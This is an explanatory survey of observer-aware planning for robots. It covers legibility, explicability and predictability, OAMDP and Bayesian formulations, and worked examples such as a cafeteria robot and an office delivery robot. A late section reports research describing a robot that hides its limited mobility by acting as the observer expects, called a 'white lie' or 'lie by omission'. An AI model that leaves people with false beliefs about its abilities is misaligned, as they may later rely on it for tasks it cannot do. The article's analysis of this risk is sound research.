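# Planning behavior that several or uncertain human observers can understand

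## What it means to plan for observers

Observer-aware planning is a branch of automated planning, the field of artificial intelligence in which a program works out in advance what a robot or software agent should do. An ordinary planner looks for actions that reach a goal efficiently. An observer-aware planner also accounts for what people will believe about the agent when they see those actions, such as what its goal is or what it will do next. Much of the research assumes a single observer whose expectations the designers already know or can learn. The problem is harder when there are several observers, or when a single observer's expectations are unknown.

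Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Lisbon, describes a cafeteria robot whose movement two customers interpret differently. The robot fills customers' glasses with water. John and Mary both ask for some while standing close together talking, John toward the robot's left and Mary toward its right. The planner decides to serve John first and computes an efficient movement, a steady straight line to his glass with the pitcher in the right arm. Because the two stand so close, the line also passes near Mary. Each concludes that their own glass is next and moves it to help, and they collide.

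The plan was sound as task planning, since the straight line was a short way to reach John's glass, and John even read it correctly. The problem was that the planner had not considered how Mary would read the movement. A wider approach from John's side might have avoided the collision, but it would have taken a longer movement. In the technical sense, observers watch an agent and draw conclusions without acting on the task, so John and Mary are observers only until they move their glasses. The theory covers how they interpret the agent while watching, which matters because a misreading can lead to a collision like this one.

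### Plans and policies

A plan is a sequence of actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a plan as valid if carrying it out ends in a state that meets the goal, and as optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. The cafeteria robot's plan might be to raise the pitcher, move it to John's glass, pour, move it to Mary's glass and pour again.

A fixed sequence of actions works when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes vary, planners often use a Markov decision process, which consists of states (where the pitcher is, which glasses are full), actions (move the arm left, pour), transition probabilities (the water usually lands in the glass and occasionally on the table) and rewards (a gain for each full glass, a small loss for each second spent). A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of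 choosing each action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

That description does not include John's and Mary's opinions. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) adds them through the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP), whose reward can also depend on the belief that the planner assumes an observer holds.

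### The agent's model and the one people ascribe to it

To estimate that belief, a planner has to allow for people being wrong about the agent. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room and can close the blinds, flip the switch or smash the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, smashing the bulbs may well be its easiest plan, but a person who doesn't know this will find the choice baffling or alarming.

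The robot's planner works from the robot's own model, which holds its actual abilities, costs and goal. The person works from an ascribed model, which holds what they take those abilities, costs and goals to be. The planner has no direct access to the ascribed model, so it has to estimate it. Sreedharan and colleagues give that estimate a separate symbol because the estimate can itself be wrong. The survey *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) lists the agent's beliefs, intentions, capabilities and reward function among the things an observer can get wrong, and adds that observers also differ in what they can perceive and how much they can compute.

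The robot needs its own model to determine which plans are possible, and the ascribed model to judge how each plan will look to the person. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that planning in the ascribed model alone and doing whatever the person expects fails because the person may expect something that the robot cannot do, or can do only with absurd effort.

Two spoken words would have settled the cafeteria case, and the theory allows for this. Miura and Zilberstein treat a signal, such as a hand gesture, as another action with its own cost and effect on belief. But people also interpret movement that isn't intended as a message. Faria notes that even without explicit signals, people follow a partner's gaze and adapt to what they think will happen next. Mary may therefore infer something false from the robot's movement even if it stays silent.

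### How an observer's belief changes

Suppose Mary sees the arm start to move. To estimate what she now thinks, the planner starts with a list of the goals, capabilities or models that she thinks the robot may have. These candidate explanations are also called types. Her list could contain only "John's glass" and "my glass". The planner also needs a prior, which is the probability she gives each candidate before the arm moves, and a likelihood, which is how probable she would find a given action if a given candidate were true.

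For the likelihood, researchers commonly use a Boltzmann observer, one who expects the agent to prefer good actions without always taking the best one. In the form that Miura and Zilberstein use, the probability of action a in state s under candidate θ is

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a | θ))

Q*(s, a | θ) is the total reward that an agent of type θ could expect if it took action a in state s and acted optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer actions with higher Q*. At β = 0, every action is equally probable under every goal, so the agent's choice gives the observer no information. Suppose one action is worth one unit less than another. At β = 1, the observer finds it about 0.37 times as probable as the better one, and at β = 3, only about 0.05 times.

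Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, apply the same exponential rule to whole movements. They reason that an observer who expects the lowest-cost motion would hardly be surprised by a slightly different one. The probability the observer assigns to a motion should therefore fall exponentially as its cost rises, without reaching zero.

Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood. If b(θ) is the observer's belief in candidate θ before the action, the belief afterwards is

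b′(θ) = P(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) · b(θ′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates θ′ and makes the new beliefs add up to one.

Miura and Zilberstein illustrate the update in a maze from Baker and colleagues' research on how people infer goals. An agent heads for one of two places, A or B. It can stay put or move in any of eight directions, it sometimes veers off course, and it is penalized for the distance it travels. With β = 1, a step south from the start has a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and about 0.05 if the goal is B.

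Suppose an observer who sees the action began with a belief of 0.50 in each goal. Multiplying gives 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.040 for A and 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 for B. Dividing 0.040 by the sum, 0.065, gives a belief in A of about 0.62. An invented second observer began with a belief of only 0.20 in A, so the products are 0.016 for A and 0.040 for B, and the resulting belief in A is about 0.29.

The step multiplied both observers' odds on A by 1.6, but the first now leans toward A while the second still thinks B more likely. If two more steps had the same ratio (also an invented assumption), the first observer's probability for A would reach about 0.80 and the second's would only just pass one half.

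The calculation assumes that the observer can see which action the agent attempted. Since the agent sometimes veers, its next position doesn't reveal the attempted action with certainty, so an observer who sees only positions has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led there. A sensor model specifies what each person can perceive.

Miura and Zilberstein cite Baker and colleagues' 2009 finding that people's ratings of an agent's possible goals correlate well with the beliefs that Bayes' rule yields. This is decent evidence that Bayes' rule describes how real people judge goals in a maze, where most people probably expect short paths. It may carry over less well to household or office tasks, for which Chakraborti and colleagues think people's expectations can differ vastly. They also doubt that a model learned from a crowd would help much with one particular person.

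Another weakness of the likelihood is that it describes an agent that considers only its task, while this agent chooses some of its actions for the observer's benefit. Miura and Zilberstein raise this problem for deceptive agents, because an observer who suspects deception may infer the opposite of what the behavior suggests. The mismatch is probably milder with a cooperative agent, since an observer who realizes that the robot is trying to be clear should still infer the right goal. This last point is an inference, not one of their results.

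### Legibility, explicability and predictability

A planner that can estimate observers' beliefs still needs to know which beliefs are worth producing. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes inferring a goal from actions from predicting actions given a goal, and most later work starts from this distinction. In the longer account by Dragan and Srinivasa, someone who sees a person pour beans into a grinder infers that the person wants coffee, while someone who already knows that the person wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder.

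**Legibility** is how strongly an agent's behavior so far leads an observer to infer its true goal, or some other true property of the agent. Miura and Zilberstein give the example of a self-driving car that slows down well before a crosswalk so that the pedestrian can tell it will stop. If the car instead brakes at the last moment, it still stops, but the pedestrian is in doubt until then. Dragan and Srinivasa originally defined legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the right goal quickly as well as confidently.

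**Explicability** is how well an agent's behavior fits something the observer expected it might do. If an agent has to darken a room, closing the blinds is explicable but smashing the bulbs isn't. The term comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose paper circulated in 2015 and appeared at a robotics conference in 2017. They proposed measuring explicability by having people watch a plan and label each action with the task it serves. An action is inexplicable if people can't find a task for it. In their example, a rover drives toward a place it has to inspect and then turns straight back, and observers can't name a task that turning back serves.

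**Predictability** is how well an observer who has seen the behavior so far can anticipate the rest of it. Suppose everyone in the cafeteria knows the robot is heading for the table by the window, and two equally short aisles lead there. Only the left aisle forks halfway along. Once the robot takes the right aisle, a customer who wants to keep out of its way knows exactly where it will go.

The vocabulary took some years to settle, so older papers can mislead a reader who expects these definitions. In 2013, predictable motion meant motion that matches what an observer expects given the goal, which is close to what others now call explicability. Zhang and colleagues wrote that legibility in the motion research was analogous to their own predictability. In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues published a taxonomy to clear this up. In it, legibility reduces ambiguity about goals, predictability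 reduces ambiguity about plans toward a known goal, and explicability measures closeness to what the observer expects. They also object to the labeling method, because a person can often name a task for an action they would never have expected. The objection seems right, since Mary could say what a robot was doing if it poured her water from a great height, even if she would never have expected it to pour that way.

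A behavior can do well on one measure and badly on another. Before the robot turns, both aisles are explicable, so nobody can predict which it will take. The step south in the maze raised the belief in A, but its likelihoods under the two goals, 0.08 and 0.05, are both below the 0.11 that each of nine actions would have if the agent chose at random. The step therefore looks odd under either goal, though slightly less so under A. Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible motion to careful handwriting, which takes effort and which nobody expects in a private diary. In their user studies, the robot often had to depart from the expected movement to convey its goal, but exaggerating past a certain point confused people and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing.

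### Who is uncertain about what

Planning for several observers, or for one unfamiliar observer, involves more than one kind of uncertainty, and these kinds are easy to confuse.

Legible behavior is meant to reduce *the observer's uncertainty about the agent*. In the cafeteria, the robot knows whose glass it will fill next, but Mary doesn't. The planner represents her doubt as a belief over candidate explanations, which the robot's actions can shift. Miura and Zilberstein warn against confusing this model with the better-known partially observable Markov decision process, in which the belief belongs to the acting agent and concerns the state of the world.

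*The agent's uncertainty about the observer* is a separate problem. The planner may not know whether Mary saw John ask first, or how efficient she thinks the robot is. Moving the pitcher more clearly doesn't answer either question. Dragan and Srinivasa say a key challenge is finding the cost that each observer expects the robot to minimize, and Zhang and colleagues describe the person's model of the robot as inherently hidden.

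*Differences among observers* can remain even when the planner has no uncertainty about any of them. A planner could have perfect models of John and Mary, and the two would still see the same movement from different sides and read it differently. Faria considers a robot that cannot be clear to everyone at once a liability to the people around it.

After the step south in the maze, the belief in A was 0.62 for an observer with one prior and 0.29 for an observer with another. If one person is watching and the planner doesn't know which prior she holds, only one of these figures applies to her, and a compromise between them hedges against a wrong guess. If two people are watching, one with each prior, both figures apply, and a compromise means that one person understands less so that the other can understand more. A planner may use the same formula in both cases, with weights that stand for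 probabilities in the first and for each person's importance in the second, but what counts as a good answer can still differ.

### The order of work

Someone designing a robot for John and Mary has to start by stating what the two should understand, because "whose glass is next" and "which way will the arm go" call for different measures. The designer then models each observer, including candidate explanations, a prior, expected behavior and a view of the scene. Combining the observers' scores into one objective, by averaging or another method, makes sense only after these models exist. The designer should then check whether any single plan can serve everyone, since for some arrangements of people and goals there may be no such plan, whatever the weights. After that, the designer can compute the plan and test it on people who had no part in making the models.

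## Writing legibility, explicability and predictability in one model

A designer has to express observers' understanding as a number before a planner can work toward it. Researchers first developed separate measures for legibility, explicability and predictability, each with different assumptions about the observer, so the measures were hard to compare and harder to combine. In 2021, two groups each proposed a model that covers all three. One model extends the Markov decision process, and the other starts from the observer's beliefs about the agent.

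### The parts of an OAMDP

Miura and Zilberstein define an OAMDP as a tuple, which is a list of parts that together specify the planning problem:

⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩

S, A, T and γ are the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process, and ι is its initial state.

Θ, B and R concern the observer. Θ is the set of types, or candidate explanations. B takes a history, meaning every state and action so far, and returns the belief that the planner assumes the observer holds at that point. R gives the reward for taking an action in a state while the observer holds a certain belief. When only the belief matters, the value of a policy over H steps is

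V = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(bₜ) ]

where bₜ is the observer's belief at time t and the sum runs from t = 0 to H.

The tuple has no separate entry for the task, so a designer who cares how long the robot takes must also include that in R, or the planner will ignore it. The costs that the observer expects the agent to account for belong in B, where they determine how each action shifts the belief. B could be any function from histories to beliefs, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly use Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann observer, because the number of histories grows exponentially and an arbitrary function could make planning intractable.

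The reward depends on the observer's belief, which depends on the history, so the robot can earn different rewards at the same position depending on the route it took. Standard methods for Markov decision processes don't allow for this. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) works around the problem by dividing the observer's possible beliefs into a regular grid.

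### Changing only the reward

For legible behavior, Miura and Zilberstein reward the planner for bringing the observer's belief close to the truth. If b* is the belief that gives probability 1 to the agent's true type θ*, the reward can be the negative distance

R(b) = −‖b − b*‖

In the maze, an observer who thinks A and B equally likely is 0.71 away from certainty about A. The step south raises the belief in A to 0.62 and shortens that distance to 0.54. Every later step earns a reward too, so the planner gains most from moves that make the goal clear early. The legible agent in their example detours south, which shows that it isn't going to B.

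They also suggest the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the target is certainty, the negative divergence, taken in the direction that stays finite, is the logarithm of the belief in the true type. The choice matters mostly for badly mistaken observers. The distance between two beliefs never exceeds 1.41, while the logarithm falls without limit as the belief in the truth approaches zero. A planner that uses the logarithm will therefore accept a much less efficient plan to avoid leaving someone confidently wrong.

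In the other main example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails one time in ten. The agent's goal is ARMS. The policy that needs the fewest actions on average starts by unstacking the S, but so does the equivalent policy for RAMS, so an observer learns nothing about the goal from that move. The most legible policy starts by putting the R on top of the A. From there, RAMS takes more actions to spell on average than ARMS, and an agent with RAMS as its goal would be unlikely to start that way.

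The most legible behavior also depends on which candidates the observer has in mind. In Miura and Zilberstein's crosswalk example, the car receives a penalty of 1,000 for hitting the pedestrian and small penalties for driving too fast or too slowly. If the observer wonders whether the car is aware of the pedestrian, the most legible policy is to brake immediately to a complete stop. In a variant, the observer wonders whether the crosswalk is close to the pedestrian or farther away, and it is actually farther away. The most legible policy is then to accelerate, because a car that expected to stop for the pedestrian would gain little by speeding up. The reward formula is the same in both cases, so a designer who guesses the wrong candidates can end up with a car that misleads the observer.

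Explicability requires adding one more candidate to the observer's list, an agent θ₀ that acts at random. The reward R(b) = −b(θ₀) makes the planner avoid behavior that looks aimless, so the agent in the maze makes progress toward its goal. The ordinary policy, which reaches the goal most efficiently, was also optimal for explicability there. This is unsurprising, since the observer's list already contained the true goal and the observer expected the agent to move toward it efficiently.

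With both rewards combined, the agent still makes a detour, but a smaller one. Moving away from both goals gives the observer information about the destination, but it also makes the agent seem more likely to be acting at random. The same tension appears when the agent has to show what it can do. For example, the observer may doubt that the agent can handle an oddly shaped R block. If the planner has a reward only for showing capability, the agent picks up the R and puts it down again, and nothing in the reward discourages it from repeating this. Adding a term for explicability penalizes the repetition.

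### The Bayesian formulation

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues present the other 2021 model in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. Their planning problem consists of the agent's true model, the set of models that the observer thinks the agent may have, the observer's prior over that set, a likelihood for each behavior under each model, and a cost function. A solution is a behavior that is possible in the true model and has the lowest cost.

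The observer's set of models includes an unknown-model hypothesis, M0, which stands for "none of the models I had in mind". Sreedharan and colleagues represent it as a model that gives every possible behavior the same small likelihood, much like Miura and Zilberstein's random agent, and they assume that its prior is lower than that of the other models. Without M0, the planner would have to assume that one of the explicit models always seems right to the observer, however strange the behavior.

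Write τ≤i for the behavior up to step i and τ>i for the rest. Up to constant factors, the three interpretability scores are then

Explicability: E(τ≤i) = 1 − P(M0 | τ≤i)

Legibility: L(τ≤i) = Σ P(M | τ≤i), over the explicit models M that have the true value of some property θ

Predictability: P(τ>i | τ≤i) = Σ P(τ>i | τ≤i, M) · P(M | τ≤i), over all models M

The property θ is often the goal but can be any part of the model. The published predictability formula has the prior P(M) as its last factor. The formula here uses the observer's updated belief instead, which follows from the rules of probability once the observer has watched i steps.

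Each score becomes a cost in the same way:

C(τ) = Σ αᵢ · (1 − score at step i)

The nonnegative weights αᵢ set how much legibility matters at each step. Suppose one plan has legibility scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95 over three steps and another has 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 (invented numbers). If every weight is 1, the costs are 0.95 and 0.75, so the second plan is better. If the last weight is 1 and the others are 0, the costs are 0.05 and 0.20, so the first plan is better even though it stays ambiguous until the end.

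Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the scores with an office robot that can move down, left and right but never back to a cell it has visited. The observer is a floor manager who thinks that the robot is delivering either coffee or mail, and knows that there may be goals she hasn't considered. The robot is in fact delivering coffee. They compare four routes:

- P1 starts in a way that suits both deliveries equally well. It is explicable, since both of the manager's models account for it, but it doesn't tell her which one is right.
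- P2 makes sense only for coffee, so it is explicable and also legible.
- P3 is an equally poor start for either delivery. After it, though, the obvious way to continue under both models is down the corridor, so the rest of the route is easy to predict.
- P4 is a very long way round for coffee and even less plausible for mail.

Whether P4 counts as legible depends on M0.

### Why a detour can fail to convey the goal

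An example with invented numbers shows how much the manager's belief in M0 can change. The manager's prior is 0.45 for coffee, 0.45 for mail and 0.10 for M0. A direct route has a likelihood of 0.2 if the robot is delivering coffee, 0.01 if it is delivering mail and 0.02 under M0. Multiplying these likelihoods by the priors gives 0.09, 0.0045 and 0.002, and dividing by their sum gives a belief of 0.93 in coffee, 0.05 in mail and 0.02 in M0.

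A long detour has likelihoods of 0.004 under coffee, 0.0001 under mail and 0.02 under M0. It separates the two deliveries better than the direct route does, because it is 40 times as probable under coffee as under mail, while the direct route is 20 times as probable. But the detour is improbable under both deliveries. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.0018, 0.000045 and 0.002, so the manager's belief in coffee is only 0.47 and her belief in M0 is 0.52. She has practically ruled out mail, but she thinks it slightly more likely than not that she has misunderstood the robot altogether.

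| Route | Coffee, with M0 | M0 | Coffee, without M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Detour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

If the designer leaves M0 out and splits the prior evenly between coffee and mail, the detour gives a belief in coffee of 0.98 and the direct route 0.95, so a planner that maximizes legibility chooses the detour. With these likelihoods, any prior for M0 above about 0.0025, far less than 0.10, reverses that choice. A designer who drops M0 because the manager is almost sure of her list may therefore get the wrong route, even if he is right about how sure she is.

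Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible. Legibility is the sum of the beliefs in some of the explicit models, and explicability is the sum of the beliefs in all of them, so legibility can never exceed explicability. In the example, explicability after the detour is 0.48, so legibility can be at most 0.48, however the remaining belief is distributed. An illegible plan can still be explicable, as P1 shows. Sreedharan and colleagues derived the claim that inexplicable plans are illegible from their model, and they had only begun to test the model's new properties with people, but the claim fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that exaggerated motion eventually made people less confident about what the robot was doing.

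### Older definitions as special cases

Earlier measures seemed to be about different things partly because their designers made different assumptions about the observer. Sreedharan and colleagues recover each measure by specifying the list of models, the prior for M0 and the weights on time steps.

| Earlier measure | Explicit models | Prior for M0 | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability as closeness to an expected plan | One | Above zero | Only the last |
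| Legibility as quick inference of the goal | One for each goal, including the true one | Zero | All, early ones more |
| Predictability after t steps | One, the agent's own | Zero | Only step t |

How explicable a plan is depends on how rational the observer expects the agent to be. As β grows without limit, she expects only optimal plans, so a plan is either explicable or not. At a finite β, the likelihood of a plan is proportional to e^(−β·(C(τ) − C(τ*))), where C(τ) is the plan's cost in her model and C(τ*) is the cost of the best plan. This gives the graded measure, in which a plan becomes less explicable the more its cost exceeds what she expected. At β = 0, every behavior is equally likely, and her model of the agent becomes M0.

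The general version also differs from a simple measure of closeness to an expected plan. Consider an invented example that leaves out all worse routes, in which β = 1 and the robot takes a route with a cost one unit higher than the best. If the observer knows of one better route, she gives the robot's choice a probability of about 0.27. If she knows of five better routes, all equally good, she gives it about 0.07. The robot's route is equally close to optimal in both cases, but in the second the robot has passed up more good alternatives, so M0 gains more probability. Sreedharan and colleagues think this matches how surprised a person should be, which seems plausible, although it assumes that she has noticed the alternatives.

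### Predictability, the hard case

Legibility and explicability concern something that stays fixed while the robot acts, such as its goal. Predictability concerns what the robot will do next, which changes with every step. Miura and Zilberstein consider two ways to fit this into an OAMDP. One is to count a trajectory as predictable in proportion to how good it is, but then the planner maximizes the ordinary task reward. The other is to have a type for each possible trajectory and raise the observer's belief in the right one, but the number of types then grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For example, a robot crossing an open room to a goal ten steps across and ten steps up has 184,756 possible trajectories, even counting only the shortest paths. Planners can reduce the computation by considering only a few of the best trajectories, but the result is then an approximation.

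Complete trajectories are also an awkward thing to predict when outcomes vary, because the agent doesn't fully control which trajectory it will follow. Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, instead have the observer make a new guess at each step. For action predictability she guesses the next action, and for state predictability the next state. They assume that she picks whichever option is most probable under her model of the agent, choosing at random if several tie. If k options tie and the agent's choice is one of them, the chance of a correct guess is 1/k, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

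R = P(correct guess) − 1

In a corridor with only one sensible way to go, continuing earns 0. In an open room where two directions are equally good, either one earns −½, and a direction the observer didn't expect earns −1. If rewards aren't discounted, the negative of a policy's value is the expected number of wrong guesses the observer makes along the way.

Planning is also much easier because the observer in the model knows the task, so her guess depends only on the current state and the planner doesn't need to track the history. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process that standard methods can solve. In simulated mazes, the agent prefers a long corridor to a shorter path through open rooms. When it has to cross a room, it heads for a wall near the exit and follows it, which leaves fewer equally good continuations.

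When outcomes are uncertain, making actions predictable and making states predictable can require different behavior. Lepers and colleagues built a maze with two corridors that take the same time on average, but one contains slippery cells where the agent may slide two cells instead of one. The agent's actions are equally easy to guess in both corridors. To make its states predictable, the planner has the agent make an unexpected first move to reach the corridor without slippery cells, since one wrong guess at the start is better than several later on. State predictability is probably the better choice if the observer wants to know where the robot will be so that she can stay out of its way.

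They tested action predictability with 17 people, who watched an agent move through seven mazes and pressed an arrow key to guess each move. The agent followed an efficient policy that chose at random among equally good moves, an efficient policy with a fixed order of preference among them, or the predictable policy. Over the seven mazes, people made on average a total of 32.4 wrong guesses with the random choice, 17.8 with the fixed preference and 10.8 with the predictable policy. The gap between the last two comes from the largest maze, where people made 10.7 wrong guesses with the fixed preference and 2.8 with the predictable policy. The predictable path there was only about 2 percent longer than the efficient one.

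In four of the five smaller mazes, however, people did slightly better with the fixed preference. They quickly learned the agent's habit and used it to guess moves that the model treats as random. The model does not account for this learning. It predicted 24.0 wrong guesses for that policy, but people made 17.8. For a robot that the same people see every day in simple surroundings, consistent habits might work nearly as well as predictable planning.

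Another weakness of the definition is that the planner's best policy may be never to finish. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, report that state predictability can lead to a policy that never reaches the goal, although the April 2024 preprint contains a proof that neither reward has this problem. In an invented example, a robot has to push through a sticky door, and each push works with a probability of 0.3. The observer's best guess is always that the robot will still be outside at the next step. Getting through would make her wrong once, so the robot can avoid any wrong guess by never pushing. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet add a small multiple of an ordinary task cost to the reward, so that the penalty for delay grows without limit.

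Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, take a different approach for agents that learn by trial and error. They minimize the entropy rate, the average uncertainty that each new step adds given the past. The entropy rate measures how random the behavior is, but captures little of what a particular observer expects. A robot with a rigid but peculiar routine would have a very low entropy rate, but a newcomer would still guess its next step wrong until she had learned the routine.

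The 2025 model of Lepers and colleagues combines all three measures in one decision process. It replaces the fixed type with a target variable, whose value at each step can depend on the current state, the action and the next state. For legibility, the target is the goal, which the model stores as a hidden part of the state. For explicability, the target's possible values also include the random agent. For predictability, the target is the next action or next state. Lepers and colleagues prove that any OAMDP with this kind of Bayesian observer can be rewritten in this form without changing which policies are best. The form also covers observers who see only part of what happens.

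### What the two formulations assume

The OAMDP of Miura and Zilberstein and the Bayesian formulation of Sreedharan and colleagues both model a single observer and assume that the planner knows her candidate explanations and prior. Both also assume that she sees everything the agent does, except that the belief update in an OAMDP can work without the attempted actions.

The two approaches differ more in how they treat time. An OAMDP produces a policy whose value is an average over possible outcomes. Its only built-in weighting of time steps is the discount, which makes early understanding count more. Sreedharan and colleagues score one complete behavior and let the designer weight each step freely, which is convenient if the observer must decide something at a known time. A designer can narrow this difference by including a clock in the states of an OAMDP and making R depend on it.

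Neither model covers in much detail an observer who watches the same robot for weeks. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest carrying the observer's final belief over from one episode to the next for legibility and predictability. Explicability is harder, because after a surprise she may form a new explanation that isn't on the planner's list. The same odd behavior will then surprise her less next time.

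Both models also assume by default that the observer doesn't expect the agent to act for her benefit. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an observer who does expect this may tolerate more inefficiency, because she can attribute it to an attempt to communicate. In the office example, suppose that such a manager finds the detour five times as likely under coffee, at 0.02 instead of 0.004 (again invented). Her belief in coffee after the detour is then 0.81 instead of 0.47. The same detour can therefore make sense to a colleague who knows how the robot plans but baffle a visitor. The planner could represent the colleague by changing B or the likelihoods, but it would then have to model what she thinks the robot thinks about her, and such nested beliefs quickly get hard to handle. An explicit message may be simpler. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura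 and Zilberstein, 2024), the planner can influence the belief through both actions and messages.

### Choosing a measure and handling conflicts

The right measure depends on what the observer will do with her conclusion. Mary has to decide whether to move her glass, so she needs to know whose glass is next before she reaches for hers. That calls for legibility, with most of the weight on the early steps. A customer walking through the same aisle as the robot needs to know its next few moves more than its goal, so predictability matters more for her. The floor manager has to notice when something has gone wrong, and explicability keeps her from stopping a robot that is working properly.

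An experiment by Lepers and colleagues shows that legibility and explicability can lead to very different behavior. Their agent has three possible goals and is visible only while it crosses one row of a grid. When the true goal is the one on the left, the explicable agent crosses at the cell straight ahead, which fits all three goals and quickly assures the observer that it isn't moving at random. The legible agent avoids that cell because appearing there would slightly favor the middle goal. It crosses at the far left instead, and returns to that visible cell several times to strengthen the observer's belief before going on to the goal. A person watching this might well conclude that the robot was stuck. The planner doesn't penalize the repetition because the legible agent's model of the observer doesn't include random movement as a possible explanation.

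Predictable behavior can also be inexplicable. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can be predictable however strange its beginning, provided that the beginning leaves only one way to continue. The office robot's route P3 is a mild example, and some participants in the maze experiment reported that the predictable agent's first choice surprised them, even though they guessed its later moves better. Whether the predictability is worth a puzzling start depends on how long the task lasts and whether the observer can tolerate being puzzled. Chakraborti and colleagues also note that explicability can rise as well as fall during a plan, because an odd first step may make sense once the observer sees where it was leading.

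A designer can combine the scores in a weighted sum, but they overlap. If M0 is on the list, maximizing legibility already discourages behavior that makes the observer doubt all her models, and adding explicability penalizes that doubt again. The extra penalty is reasonable if it is worse for people to think the robot is broken than to mistake one errand for another. Otherwise, it makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be.

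### When explicable behavior confirms a false belief

High explicability means that the observer can account for the behavior with some model on her list, but that model may be the wrong one. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that planning for explicability matters mainly when the agent's true model isn't on the list. If it were, the agent could usually follow its own best plan and the observer could account for it.

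In the earlier example, a robot that has trouble moving around has to darken a room. If it struggles over to the blinds because the person expects it to go there, she sees nothing odd, and each trip slightly strengthens her false belief that it moves easily. Sreedharan and colleagues measure deception by how little probability the observer gives the agent's true model. By that measure the robot is as deceptive as it can be, because its true model isn't among those she considers and so has zero probability. They suggest that such behavior could count as a white lie, because it is meant to make the interaction easier and isn't malicious.

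They also describe a more restrained version, in which the robot considers only the plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one that best fits what the person expects. They call this a lie by omission, because the robot does nothing it wouldn't otherwise have had reason to do, but leaves her false belief in place. Under this restriction, all the plans the robot can choose from may look strange to her. For example, smashing the bulbs could be the only optimal plan for the robot with poor mobility.

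How much the white lie matters probably depends on what the person will later rely on the robot to do. If she only wants the room dark, her mistake about its mobility is harmless. But what she wrongly learned from the blinds is dangerous if she might send the robot to fetch medicine from another floor. In that case, the robot would do better to show her its limits through legible behavior or tell her about them.

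## Describing what each observer expects and can see

Both an OAMDP and the Bayesian formulation need an observer model before a planner can solve them. For the cafeteria robot, the designer has to supply one model for John and another for Mary. Each model has five entries: candidate explanations, a prior, the rationality parameter β, a weight on M0 and a sensor model. The advice on filling them in comes partly from published practice and partly from inference based on how each entry is used in Bayes' rule.

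### Filling in one observer model

The list of *candidate explanations* can start from the errands the robot runs in that place, but people also come up with explanations the designer didn't expect. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people a simple robot that rose and then came down toward its goal. In their model, the robot had one fixed goal throughout, but several participants wrote that it "appeared to be changing goals" as it came down. Bayes' rule can't move belief to an explanation that isn't on the list, so a planner using this list can't predict that kind of doubt. Asking a few people an open question before showing them any list is an easy way to find missing explanations. An unnecessary candidate usually does less harm than a missing one, though the robot may take a detour to rule out something nobody suspected.

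The *prior* depends on what the person already knows, such as that John asked first. The designer can ask her to divide 100 points among the candidate goals before the robot moves. The robot's log is a poor source for the prior of a visitor who has never seen the robot work. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give every goal the same prior probability, as do Lepers and colleagues. A wrong prior mostly delays the observer's recognition of the goal. In the maze, the observer who began with a belief of 0.20 in A needs to see about three steps south to reach the even odds that the other observer started with. That delay hardly matters on a long route, but on a short one Mary may have moved her glass before she recognizes the robot's goal.

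The *rationality parameter* β can be interpreted only relative to the unit of cost. In the mazes of Lepers and colleagues, each move costs 0.01, hitting a wall costs 1 and β is 100. A step in the wrong direction adds 0.02 to the cost, counting the step back, so the observer considers it about 0.14 times as probable as the best move (ignoring discounting). She gives hitting a wall a probability of practically zero. Nikolaidis and colleagues have no separate β, and their cost is half the squared speed added up over time. Switching from meters to centimeters would multiply that cost by 10,000, which would have the same effect as multiplying β by 10,000.

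A safer way to set β is to show people short clips of movements that waste different amounts of effort, ask which goal the robot has and how sure they are, and fit β to their answers. In a hypothetical example, a robot can move left, which is best for goal A but wastes one unit of effort if the goal is B, or right, which is best for B but wastes one unit if the goal is A. If the observer starts undecided and β is 3, one move to the left raises her belief in A to 0.95. If β is 1, that move raises it only to 0.73, and she needs to see three such moves to reach 0.95. A planner that overestimates β will therefore stop signaling the goal before the observer is sure enough, and one that underestimates β will exaggerate its movements more than necessary.

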